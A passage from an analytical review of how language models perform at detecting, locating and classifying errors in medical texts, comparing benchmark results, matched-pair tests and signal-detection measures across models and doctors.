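### Where over-criticism comes from

Many of the leading models of 2025 often flagged correct texts as wrong, which He and colleagues call "over-criticism". Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all flagged more than 60% of the correct texts in MedFact, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged more than half of the correct exam-based texts in MEDEC. Not all language models do this. GPT-4.1, o1 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each missed a larger share of the errors than the share of correct texts they flagged.

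The same model can also flag texts as wrong much more readily on one test than on another. Two studies, one by He and colleagues and one by Iwase and colleagues, tested the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. On MedFact, it flagged 61% of the wrong texts and 27% of the correct ones. On the exam-based texts in MEDEC, it flagged 89% of the wrong texts and 83% of the correct ones. The language, the kind of text and the prompt all differed, so it is hard to tell which caused the change. But a hospital or publisher couldn't safely assume that a model's false-alarm rate on one kind of text would hold for another.

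OpenAI's later models flagged texts as wrong more often than its earlier ones. On MedFact, recall rose from 63% for o1 to 90% for o3, while the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to about 70%. On MEDEC, GPT-5 likewise flagged texts more often than GPT-4.1. If developers make a model better at finding possible problems without making it better at judging which ones matter, it will catch more errors but also flag more correct texts. That would help explain why accuracy on MEDEC did not improve between 2024 and 2025.

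Myles and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to the standard prompt, which gives models little guidance on how serious a problem must be to count as an error. The prompt allows for a correct text, but it ends with "Finding and correcting the error requires medical knowledge and reasoning", which could easily suggest that there is an error to find. The prompt that raised GPT-5 to 78.5% tells it to be conservative and to correct only what is clearly wrong. With that prompt, GPT-5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed slightly more errors. So at least some of its false alarms came from a low threshold for objecting, which a prompt can change, and not from an inability to tell correct medical statements from incorrect ones.

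Even a well-balanced score doesn't show that a model is reacting to the error itself. The model could be flagging texts on difficult subjects and passing texts on easy ones, which is why Zhang and Beheshti prefer to test matched pairs.

### Models released in 2026

All the models above are about a year old or older, and their developers have since replaced most of them. A search in early December 2026 found no single-error detection scores for models released that year. *MedGuards* (2026), published in June, still compares its new system for correcting medical errors with older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

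In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran a suite of 30 medical tests, including MEDEC's 597 exam-based test texts, on models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from late 2025. They ranked the models by how often each one beat the others across many tests. GPT-5.2 came first in the group of tests that includes MEDEC, but the ranking doesn't show how many errors it caught or how many correct texts it flagged.

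The closest evidence on late-2026 models comes from a test of triage, which means deciding which patients need urgent attention. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), released on 1 October, gives a model a summary of the age, sex, symptoms and medical history a patient reported to a family doctor. The model lists up to five possible diagnoses and may flag one as concerning. As in error detection, the model must choose between raising an alarm and leaving a case alone, although it has no faulty sentence to find. The test reports false alarms and missed alarms separately.

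The dataset has 640 serious cases and 260 benign ones. A model misses a serious case if it flags nothing or only something harmless, and over-escalates a benign case if it flags a serious condition.

| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
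| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (late 2025) | 2.0% | 40.4% |

The first five models in the table had the highest overall scores of the 20 tested, too close together to rank. They missed about one serious case in 50 and escalated more than one benign case in four. So the strongest models of 2026 still lean towards escalating, at least in triage, where there are good reasons to do so. Cortico Health Technologies cites triage research in which the accepted rates are about 5% for missed serious cases and 35% for unnecessary escalations. All five models were within both limits.

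More encouragingly, the newer models missed about as many serious cases as GPT-5.2 but escalated far fewer benign ones, so they got better at telling the two apart rather than simply raising their threshold for escalation. Error detection may have improved in the same way since 2025, but nobody appears to have published a test that would show whether it has.

The triage results also warrant caution. The patients are synthetic, and their conditions come from a list of only 49. The designers set aside cases whose right answer was unclear from the summary, which tended to be the harder ones. Two of the ranked models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote the reference judgments that the designers used to validate the scoring rules, and a third, Claude Opus 5.5, helped draft the rules. All three finished in the top four. Cortico Health Technologies, which sells clinical software, discloses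 this and says a check by clinicians is under way.

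## Telling a wrong text from its corrected version

The MEDEC note about the overactive enzyme and its corrected version are identical except that one ends with homocystinuria and the other with gout. A model that flags any note about rare enzymes will flag both, and it will get credit for catching the error even though the error didn't affect its verdict. Zhang and Beheshti published a test in August 2026 that reveals this problem. The model judges each version in a separate run, without seeing the other, and the researchers then combine the two verdicts.

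### Four outcomes for each pair

A matched pair can come out in four ways. The counts below belong to an invented checker that judged 100 pairs.

| Outcome | Wrong version | Correct version | Observed pairs | Expected if the verdicts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | Flagged | Passed | 24 | 32 |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged | 56 | 48 |
| Both passed | Passed | Passed | 16 | 8 |
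| Both inverted | Passed | Flagged | 4 | 12 |

The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in the top row, here 24%. When an editor fixes a flagged mistake and runs the checker again, the checker stops flagging the text if the pair is both-correct but keeps flagging it if the pair is both-flagged, however good the correction.

The checker flagged 80 wrong versions (24 + 56) and passed 40 correct ones (24 + 16), so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 40%. If its verdict on one version were statistically independent of its verdict on the other, the chance of getting both right would be the product of the two:

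expected both-correct rate = sensitivity × specificity = 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%

For a coin-flipper the product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which Zhang and Beheshti use as the chance level.

The both-correct rate can't exceed the smaller of sensitivity and specificity, which is 40% for this checker, because a pair counts only if the checker flags the wrong version and passes the correct one. A checker that always answers "error" has a specificity of zero and so a both-correct rate of zero, despite its F1 of 0.67.

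Zhang and Beheshti divide the observed rate by the expected one and call the result the independence ratio. Here it is 24 ÷ 32, or 0.75. A ratio below 1 means that the two verdicts match more often than they would if they were independent, presumably because the checker is reacting to the text that both versions share.

A low ratio does not by itself show a lack of ability. In the table, the observed column has eight fewer both-correct pairs than the expected column, but it also has eight fewer inverted pairs, so the difference between the two outcomes is 20 pairs in both columns. The differences must match because the both-correct rate minus the inverted rate always equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. Any judge who finds some cases more suspicious than others, including a good doctor, could have a ratio below 1.

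### Fifteen open-weight models

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data to another company. The models ranged in size from 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and five had extra medical training.

The pairs came from four test sets in three languages:

- 286 English pairs from MEDEC's exam-based texts. MEDEC doesn't list which texts belong together, so the researchers matched them by shared wording, and 25 wrong texts were left without a partner.
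- 104 English and 100 Chinese pairs from *MedErrBench*.
- 190 Japanese pairs from MedRECT, built from only 105 different correct texts, so one false alarm could spoil several pairs.

The researchers ran every test on each model under four settings. A neutral prompt asked for an ordinary clinical review, and a conservative one told the model to prefer "no error" when a note was incomplete or ambiguous. They ran each prompt once with the model always choosing its most likely next word and once with some randomness. No prompt included solved examples.

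Averaged over the tests and settings, 13 of the 15 models had a both-correct rate below 25%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-32B did best with 28.0%, followed by UltraMedical 70B, a medical version of Meta's Llama, with 25.7%. The independence ratio averaged 0.73 and was below 1 for every model on every test set. Many models quoted the faulty sentence as evidence and then flagged the corrected version too.

F1 would have been a poor basis for choosing a model. On three of the four test sets, none of the top three models by F1 was in the top three by both-correct rate. On the MEDEC texts, Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B had the three highest F1 scores and the three lowest both-correct rates, all under 6%. The rankings differ because some models flag texts much more often than others. Across the 60 combinations of model and test set, the share of texts flagged correlated at +0.85 with F1 and −0.49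 with the both-correct rate.

### Is 25% the right bar?

Zhang and Beheshti describe the 13 models as worse than chance at telling a wrong text from its corrected version. This is numerically accurate, but it makes some of the models sound worse than they are.

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran the same kind of test on computer code, pairing a function that has a security flaw with its repaired version. A checker that ignores what it reads and flags a fixed share *p* of everything gets both versions right in *p*(1 − *p*) of pairs. This is 25% only if *p* is one half, and it falls to 9% if *p* is 90%. A model that flags most texts can therefore have some real ability and still score below 25%.

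The proposed remedy is to subtract the share of inverted pairs, where the checker flags only the correct version, from the share of pairs where it judges both versions correctly. A checker that ignores the text then has a net score of zero on average, however often it flags. Using the net score can change which model ranks higher. On 1,000 pairs of code functions, the small Qwen3-8B judged both versions correctly in 20.7% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 in only 17.7%. But Qwen inverted 11.2% of the pairs and Claude 1.9%, so Claude has the higher net score, at 15.8 percentage points to Qwen's 9.5.

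The same subtraction works for the medical results, because Zhang and Beheshti report each model's average sensitivity and specificity. The last two columns below are approximate because those averages include unpaired texts.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both correct | Inverted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69% | 51% | 28% | 7% | 21 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47% | 74% | 26% | 5% | 21 |
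| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 56% | 23% | 6% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64% | 51% | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85% | 21% | 10% | 4% | 6 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 1 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Llama 3.1-70B is below the 25% threshold, but when it gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right about four times in five, compared with half the time for random guessing. Gemma 3-4B, however, is close to chance. A net score of 21 out of a possible 100 is still poor, so the criticism of these models is mostly fair, although it is inaccurate to call them "worse than random".

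The net score is also just balanced accuracy rescaled (twice the balanced accuracy, minus one). On matched pairs, a model whose answers depend only on a text's subject already gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, because both versions have the same subject. Zhang and Beheshti therefore seem to go too far when they write that only pairwise evaluation can separate ability from bias at these accuracy levels. The four outcomes add information about how the model fails.

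### Ability and threshold

A model can have a low both-correct rate because it can't distinguish the wrong text from the corrected one, or because it can but its threshold for flagging an error is too high or too low. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s for human observers, separates these two causes.

The theory treats a checker as forming an impression of how suspicious each text is and flagging those above some threshold. Wrong texts look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines them, d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two groups, in units of their spread, and the criterion *c* is where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between them:

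d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the checker cannot tell the groups apart. A negative *c* means it tends to flag texts, and a positive *c* means it tends not to.

Zhang and Beheshti don't calculate these values, but their results allow it. The table uses the 597 MEDEC texts and the runs without randomness.

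| Model and prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | *c* | Sensitivity × specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B, neutral | 85.5% | 26.6% | 0.43 | −0.84 | 23% |
| Qwen 3-32B, conservative | 52.1% | 64.7% | 0.43 | +0.16 | 34% |
| UltraMedical 70B, neutral | 64.0% | 64.3% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 41% |
| UltraMedical 70B, conservative | 15.8% | 95.1% | 0.65 | +1.33 | 15% |
| Gemma 3-27B, neutral | 94.2% | 7.7% | 0.15 | −1.50 | 7% |
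| Gemma 3-27B, conservative | 46.3% | 62.9% | 0.24 | +0.21 | 29% |

The conservative prompt raised Qwen's expected both-correct rate from 23% to 34% by moving its threshold, without changing its d′. The same prompt made UltraMedical, which had been almost perfectly balanced, far too cautious. Gemma's expected rate quadrupled although its ability to tell the two versions apart stayed close to zero, so a rate slightly above 25% isn't good evidence of ability either. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes the same pattern in a different task, refusing unsafe requests.

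These d′ values are rough. With about 300 texts of each kind, chance alone could move them by 0.2 or more. The formula also assumes that the two groups are equally spread out, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every language model it tested. When the spreads differ, d′ can change with the threshold. The differences between prompts in the table are too small to mean anything, but the difference between a d′ of 0.2 and one of 0.7 is probably meaningful.

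The threshold explains only part of these models' poor results. With a d′ of 0.43, the best possible threshold gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 58% each and an expected both-correct rate of 34%. The average independence ratio on this test set was 0.69, which would lower the actual rate to about 23%. Zhang and Beheshti also found that at least 13 of the 15 models stayed below 25% under either prompt. Better instructions might have helped individual models a good deal (Llama 3.1-70B ranged from 9% to 45% on the English *MedErrBench* texts, depending on the setting), but most of the 15 were too poor at telling wrong texts from corrected ones for a better threshold to help much.

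### Larger models

GPT-5 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5 from August 2025 and the only proprietary model that Zhang and Beheshti tried, got both versions right in 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model. Its sensitivity and specificity would give 47.1% if its answers on the two versions were independent, so its independence ratio was about 0.90. These results come from two runs on one test set, and the model may have seen the texts in training.

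Nobody appears to have published both-correct rates for the leading models on medical texts, but we can estimate their range from the sensitivity and specificity implied by Iwase and colleagues' results on the same 597 texts. A model's both-correct rate can't be higher than the smaller of those two figures. It also can't be lower than the model's net score, because the inverted rate can't be negative. These limits assume that the 25 wrong texts without a partner were typical.

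| Model (all 2025) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both-correct rate must lie between | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86% | 63% | 49% and 63% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 77% | 46% and 69% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 45% | 41% and 45% | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 44% | 32% and 44% | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 99% | 23% | 22% and 23% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 17% | 6% and 17% | 0.3 |

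Four of the six models would beat every open-weight model in Zhang and Beheshti's study on these texts, even at the bottom of their range. Model size and training evidently matter a lot, and the finding that 13 of 15 models fell short shouldn't be generalized to frontier models.

GPT-5 has the highest d′ in the table but only a middling both-correct rate, mainly because of its threshold. With the same d′ and a midpoint threshold, it would catch about 80% of the errors and pass about 80% of the correct texts, for an expected both-correct rate of 64%. This is a projection from one point on a curve, but it fits the 78.5% accuracy that GPT-5 reached with the more conservative prompt. The projection would also put GPT-5 level with the better of the two doctors. The threshold matters even more for gpt-oss-120b, whose both-correct rate can't reach 25% even though its d′ is more than three times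 Qwen 3-32B's.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can score two versions differently and still give both the same verdict. A GPT-family model scored MEDEC texts from 0 to 10, including 156 wrong texts and their corrected versions, each read separately. The wrong version got the lower score in 83% of pairs, with ties counting as half. The flags were much less useful, because with one prompt the model flagged 88% of the wrong texts but also 53% of a separate set of correct ones. Adding a clause that asked it to check for completeness as well raised these rates to 97% and 73%. Multiplying sensitivity by specificity gives the expected share of pairs in which the model judges both versions correctly, which is 41% with the first prompt and 26% with the added clause. That is a drop of more than a third, although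 the scores separated wrong from correct texts almost equally well with both prompts.

Results from outside medicine are mixed. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's test on code, GPT-5.2 flagged both the flawed and the corrected version in 82% of pairs and got both right in only 11%, so a frontier model can still fail this kind of test badly. But some of the flaws can't be recognised from the function alone, and nobody measured how well people would do.

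*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested models from late 2026 on a task closer to medical error detection than the triage cases. The models checked a colleague's calculation, such as a radiation dose, that was either correct or contained one planted error. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. On matched pairs, these rates would guarantee a both-correct rate of at least about 93%. Gemma 3-27B, which also took Zhang and Beheshti's test, was again near chance, flagging 69% of the faulty calculations and 61% of the correct ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer open-weight model, also over-flagged, with false alarms on 42% of the correct calculations.

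A calculation, unlike a decision about whether to refer a patient for an endoscopy, has a definite answer that the model can work out for itself. Most of the planted errors were also large. Nusrat's results make it likely that the 2026 models would also do better than the 2025 models on medical prose, but they give little idea of how much better.

### What a frontier-scale replication would show

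A repeat of the matched-pair test on the leading models of 2026 would need to vary the threshold, using prompts that range from lenient to strict. Zhang and Beheshti already have models report their confidence from 0 to 100, which could serve the same purpose if it tracks how likely the models rate an error to be. If a model flags both versions of most pairs but consistently rates the wrong one as more likely to contain an error, its threshold is at fault, and a hospital could fix much of the problem with better instructions. If it rates both versions as equally likely to contain an error at every setting, the model lacks the knowledge or isn't applying it, and changing the threshold won't help.

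The replication would also need cleaner texts, because Zhang and Beheshti used the MEDEC texts without the screening that Iwase and colleagues applied. The two versions of a pair differ in only one sentence, so any mistake the annotators overlooked appears in both. An accurate model should then flag both versions, which counts as a failure on the test. The better the model, the larger the share of its "both flagged" pairs that is likely to come from these overlooked mistakes.

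## Finding where the error is

A model that flags a text containing an error is scored as having detected it, even if the model objected to something else. Matched pairs reveal this indirectly, but asking the model where the error is tests it more directly. The location also matters in practice, because an editor who follows a misplaced objection will change a true sentence and leave the false one in print.

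### Sentence numbers and marked phrases

In MEDEC and *MedErrBench*, a program compares the model's sentence number with the answer key. This makes scoring easy but gives no credit for near misses. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that when finding an error required linking several sentences, models sometimes picked the sentence next to the right one. Some of those answers are probably more reasonable than a score of zero implies. In the gout note, for example, the diagnosis contradicts the enzyme result in the sentence before it. Changing the enzyme result would also have made the note consistent, but only the diagnosis counts as the error.

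Models answer MedFact in free prose, so He and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score the answers, including its own. The basic prompt doesn't require models to quote the wrong phrase, so GPT-4o judged whether each explanation identified the phrase that medical professionals had marked. On a random tenth of the answers, its judgments agreed closely with those of human experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Those answers came from only three models, all Chinese, so agreement could be lower for models that write their explanations differently.

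The published localisation scores fit these definitions:

precision = errors located ÷ (errors located + correct texts flagged)

recall = errors located ÷ all wrong texts

If a model flags a text that contains an error but identifies the wrong phrase, the error doesn't count as located, which lowers the model's recall. This also lowers its precision if it has flagged any correct texts, because those false alarms count against precision even though correct texts contain no error to locate.

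### How often a flag points to the real error

XiaoYi, a medical model from June 2025, had the best localisation F1 of any model in the main comparison on MedFact. It scored 0.686 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, while three medical professionals averaged 0.701. Xunfei Healthcare makes XiaoYi and employs He and colleagues.

Under the scoring rules, a model's F1 can't be higher for localisation than for detection, because it can only locate errors in texts it has flagged, and the same false alarms count against both scores. Every model had a lower F1 for localisation. He and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to pinpoint errors they have detected, though the professionals' F1 fell too, from 0.752 to 0.701.

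Dividing localisation recall by detection recall is more informative, because it gives the share of cases in which the checker identified the real error when it flagged a text that contained one. The table shows this share for the basic prompt, with counts calculated from the published scores.

| Checker | Wrong texts flagged | Error located | Located ÷ flagged | Correct texts flagged | Share of all flags that point to a real error |
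|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoYi (2025) | 806 | 743 | 92% | 398 | 62% |
| o3 (2025) | 948 | 860 | 91% | 746 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 1,027 | 883 | 86% | 1,000 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 963 | 802 | 83% | 792 | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 847 | 606 | 72% | 550 | 43% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 843 | 592 | 70% | 600 | 41% |
| Grok-4 (2025) | 921 | 245 | 27% | 671 | 15% |
| Medical professionals | 778 | 697 | 90% | 233 | 69% |

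When XiaoYi and o3 flagged a wrong text, they identified the error about as reliably as the professionals did. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were slightly less reliable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet pointed to something other than the error in almost three cases out of ten.

These ratios could overstate how well models locate the error if they raise many objections. The prompt doesn't limit the number of objections, so an explanation that lists five faults has a better chance of including the real one. If GPT-4o counted any mention of the marked phrase as correct, some of Gemini's 86% may come from long lists.

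Gemini's localisation F1 is only 0.60, mostly because of false alarms. If it had located the error in every wrong text it flagged, its F1 would have risen only to 0.67. If it had located errors only as well as it did but raised 233 false alarms, the same number as the professionals, its F1 would have been 0.81.

Grok-4's 27% is questionable. The model detected errors about as well as o3, yet it apparently located fewer of them than II-Medical-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. Its results are even stranger with step-by-step prompting, where it flagged 86% of the wrong texts and 62% of the correct ones. If the two sets of texts were otherwise equally likely to be flagged, the error itself must have triggered the flag in at least 23% of the wrong texts, but Grok-4 was credited with locating the error in only 17%.

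More likely, Grok-4 often found the error but did not describe it in a way that GPT-4o could match to the marked phrase. The researchers checked GPT-4o's scoring on answers from three models, and Grok-4 was not one of them. Other models also lost credit over the form of their answers. In a text on recurrent mouth ulcers, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified ultraviolet light and liquid nitrogen as the unsuitable treatments but omitted the verdict line that the prompt required, and He and colleagues list the answer as a failure. Until someone rereads Grok-4's explanations to settle the matter, its score is weak evidence about its ability.

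### The right verdict for the wrong reason

One MedFact text describes primary aldosteronism, a disease in which the adrenal glands release too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure and lowers potassium. According to the text, patients usually have relatively mild high blood pressure. The answer key marks this as the error, because the high blood pressure is typically persistent and hard to treat. The text also correctly states that very low potassium can trigger ventricular fibrillation, a lethal heart rhythm.

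Qwen3-235B-A22B, an Alibaba model from 2025, flagged the text, which counts as a successful detection. But it judged the sentence about mild high blood pressure to be probably correct and objected to the one about ventricular fibrillation. In its conclusion, it also confused ventricular fibrillation with atrial fibrillation, a different and usually less dangerous heart rhythm that the text never mentions.

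He and colleagues call this being "correct for the wrong reason" and trace it to gaps in medical knowledge. Their experts sorted DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on the localisation task by cause and attributed 76% of them to such gaps, which include confusing related conditions and relying on outdated information. But some apparent cases may arise because a wrong text contains a second flaw that the annotators missed. A model that objects to that flaw will also seem to have flagged the text for the wrong reason.

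### Models and doctors on MEDEC

MEDEC's main localisation score is the share of all texts for which the checker gives the right sentence number, or −1 when the text is correct. The table compares the two doctors with two OpenAI models from 2025, which Ahmed and colleagues tested with ten randomly chosen solved examples in each prompt. The last three columns combine the published results for each error type, and the doctors' figures in them are approximate.

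| Checker | Right verdict | Right sentence or −1 | Errors flagged | Errors located | Located ÷ flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.1% | 64.4% | 96% | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.2% | 67.0% | 67% | 61% | 90% |
| First doctor | 79.6% | 65.9% | 81% | 66% | 82% |
| Second doctor | 71.6% | 66.8% | 71% | 66% | 93% |

The first doctor was clearly better than either model at judging whether a text contained an error, but that lead disappeared when they also had to identify the sentence containing it. In about one in five of the texts that this doctor correctly flagged, the doctor picked a sentence other than the one with the error. The doctors agreed on the sentence, or on there being no error, in only 57.9% of the texts they both read, so their average score on those texts could not have exceeded 79%.

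GPT-5 had the lowest score for naming the right sentence, even though it located 20 percentage points more of the errors than either doctor. False alarms again lowered its score, because it flagged more than half of the correct texts and gave a sentence number for each one when the right answer was −1.

When the two models flagged a text that did contain an error, they identified the right sentence about 90% of the time. This is easier than it sounds, because the errors planted in the exam-based texts were of predictable kinds.

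Models can also locate some errors that they fail to flag. GPT-4.1 located 62% of the errors when it was given similar solved examples instead of random ones. Ahmed and colleagues then ran it on only the 475 texts with errors, so it no longer had to decide whether there was one, and it located 79%. That is about 80 more errors, most of them in texts that it had previously passed. Part of the gain could be educated guessing, since a model can pick the most suspicious sentence when every text contains an error. But GPT-4.1 must often have had some indication of which sentence was wrong that wasn't enough for it to flag the text.

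### Evidence Contrastive Analysis

Zhang and Beheshti examined the same problem using matched pairs, two versions of a text that differ in one sentence. Their prompts required each model to quote the words it identified as wrong, then give a short analysis, a confidence score and a verdict. Their method, Evidence Contrastive Analysis, compares the quotations from the two versions. A quotation counts as a hit if it overlaps with the sentence that differs, either by containing the same string of text or by covering at least 60% of the words.

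Suppose a note wrongly lists *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection, and the corrected version lists *Haemophilus influenzae*. A model that quotes the bacterium in the wrong note has found the error. If it also flags the corrected note and quotes the bacterium there, it has identified the relevant detail in both notes but misclassified the corrected one.

The researchers applied this to pairs in which a model had flagged both versions. On the exam-based MEDEC texts, their 15 open-weight models, each run four times, produced 9,428 such cases.

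| Version in which the model quoted the differing sentence | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both versions | 39% |
| Wrong version only | 30% |
| Corrected version only | 6% |
| Neither version | 17% |
| No usable quotation | 7% |

The models quoted the true error in 69% of these cases, whereas a randomly chosen sentence would be right about 13% of the time. A second scoring method, which used software to find the sentence closest in meaning to the quotation, gave 65% to 67%. Results ranged from 46% for Llama 3.2-3B to 87% for Qwen 3-32B. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that models can locate the relevant sentence but often can't judge whether it is correct.

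The corrected version of each text offers a fairer comparison than a random sentence, because the models tend to quote some sentences whether or not they are wrong. They quoted the sentence that differed between versions in 45% of the corrected texts, where it contained no error, so the error itself raised the rate by only about 24 percentage points. On the English *MedErrBench* texts, the models quoted that sentence in 87% of the wrong versions and 82% of the corrected ones, which suggests they were mostly picking out the sentence that stated a conclusion. Zhang and Beheshti accept that their method doesn't test understanding and that prominent medical terms may account for some of the hits.

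In 30% of cases, a model quoted the sentence only when it contained the error, which looks more like real error-finding. In the corrected version, the model no longer objected to that sentence but found fault with another one. It was over-criticizing the rest of the note, and judging the planted error better would not have prevented that.

These models had to quote a supposed error before writing any analysis, which may have made matters worse. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so once it has quoted a passage as an error, it may be more likely to continue with reasons why the passage is wrong.

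### Two opposite conclusions

He and colleagues conclude that models can often tell that a text contains an error but have trouble finding it. Zhang and Beheshti conclude almost the reverse, that models find the incorrect passage but can't tell whether it is wrong. Yet the two studies report similar rates of locating errors. Apart from Grok-4, the models in the MedFact table located the error in 70% to 92% of the wrong texts they flagged, and the smaller models in the matched-pair study did so in 69% of cases. Such figures look poor beside the models' own detection scores but good beside random guessing.

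False alarms on correct texts account for much of the remaining disagreement. On MedFact, they lower localisation F1 even when a model finds nearly every error. The matched-pair analysis includes only pairs in which the model flagged the corrected version, so every case contains a misjudgment. It leaves out pairs in which the model found the error and accepted the corrected text.

On MedFact, Gemini 2.5 Pro located 83% of all the errors, but its verdicts barely distinguished wrong texts from correct ones. An editor who checked every phrase it objected to would find most of the errors, but would also have to review its objections to 1,000 correct texts.

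False alarms don't explain every failure to locate an error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often flagted texts that did contain an error, but for the wrong reason. Models can also identify an error and then dismiss it. One MedFact text wrongly lists two antibiotics that damage the kidneys as triggers of hepatorenal syndrome, a loss of kidney function caused by liver disease. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly stated that such drugs cause a different kind of kidney failure, but then concluded that the link must be real because the text mentioned it, and judged the text correct.

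Zhang and Beheshti suggest training models on contrasting pairs, or splitting the task into finding the suspicious sentence and deciding whether it is wrong. *MedGuards* already uses separate prompts for detecting and locating errors. One of its locating prompts allows the answer "NAN" for a report with no error, so the system can still reject a false alarm at that step. GPT-4.1's 79% suggests that finding a suspicious sentence is the easier step, but a two-step system would still need a better way to decide when the sentence is acceptable.

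## Which kinds of error are missed

A model that catches most errors overall could still miss most errors of one dangerous kind, such as wrong doses. MEDEC, MedErrBench and MedFact label each error by type, so researchers can calculate sensitivity for each type. They can calculate the false-alarm rate only for each dataset as a whole, because correct texts have no error type.

### The five error types in MEDEC

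MEDEC sorts its errors into five types. *MedErrBench*, which adopted the same five, defines them roughly as follows:

- Diagnosis errors name the wrong disease.
- Management errors involve the wrong next step, such as a test, a period of observation or a decision to send the patient home.
- Treatment errors involve the wrong main intervention, often an operation or other procedure.
- Pharmacotherapy errors involve the wrong drug, or the wrong dose, route or duration.
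- Causal organism errors blame the wrong microbe for an infection.

The table shows how two OpenAI models from 2025 and two doctors did on the test set's 475 errors, according to Ahmed and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is the share of errors the checker flagged, and the second is the share it both flagged and traced to the right sentence. Each prompt to the models included ten randomly chosen solved examples, and each doctor read only part of the test set.

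| Error type | Texts | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 174 | 97% / 86% | 68% / 61% | 83% / 69% | 72% / 68% |
| Management | 168 | 94% / 80% | 62% / 52% | 83% / 60% | 69% / 63% |
| Treatment | 58 | 97% / 93% | 71% / 66% | 72% / 68% | 73% / 70% |
| Pharmacotherapy | 57 | 96% / 89% | 77% / 75% | 80% / 72% | 82% / 76% |
| Causal organism | 18 | 100% / 100% | 72% / 67% | 73% / 73% | 43% / 29% |

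GPT-5 flagged at least 94% of the texts with each type of error, so its flagging rates are of little use for judging which types are harder for it to detect. It also flagged about 55% of the correct texts, which means it would have flagged many of the incorrect ones whatever error they contained. A better measure is how often it identified the sentence containing the error.

By that measure, management errors were the hardest of the four common types for both models and both doctors. GPT-5 identified the sentence with the error in 134 of the 168 texts. The other 34 errors were half of all those it failed to locate in the test set. It marked 10 of those 34 texts as correct and flagged a different sentence in the other 24.

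GPT-5 is probably somewhat worse at locating management errors than other errors. It located 80% of management errors and 89% of all other errors combined, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The gap between management errors and diagnosis errors alone could be due to chance.

How often each type of error is missed also depends on where annotators drew the line between management and treatment, the two labels that people confused most often in *MedErrBench*. Its definition of management excludes surgery, yet one of its examples of a management error replaces a chest tube with open chest surgery. If MEDEC's labels are similarly blurred, it makes sense to count the two types together. GPT-5 located 83% of management and treatment errors combined, close to its 86% for diagnosis errors.

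Causal organism errors are too rare to support firm conclusions. GPT-4.1 flagged 13 of the 18 (95% confidence interval 49% to 88%), and its rates for all other error types fall within that interval. The doctors read even fewer of these texts. The first doctor's 73% must be 8 out of 11, and the second doctor's 43% is either 3 out of 7 or 6 out of 14. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the random examples with similar ones, GPT-5's rate fell from 100% to 89%, a difference of two texts.

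### Why management errors are hard

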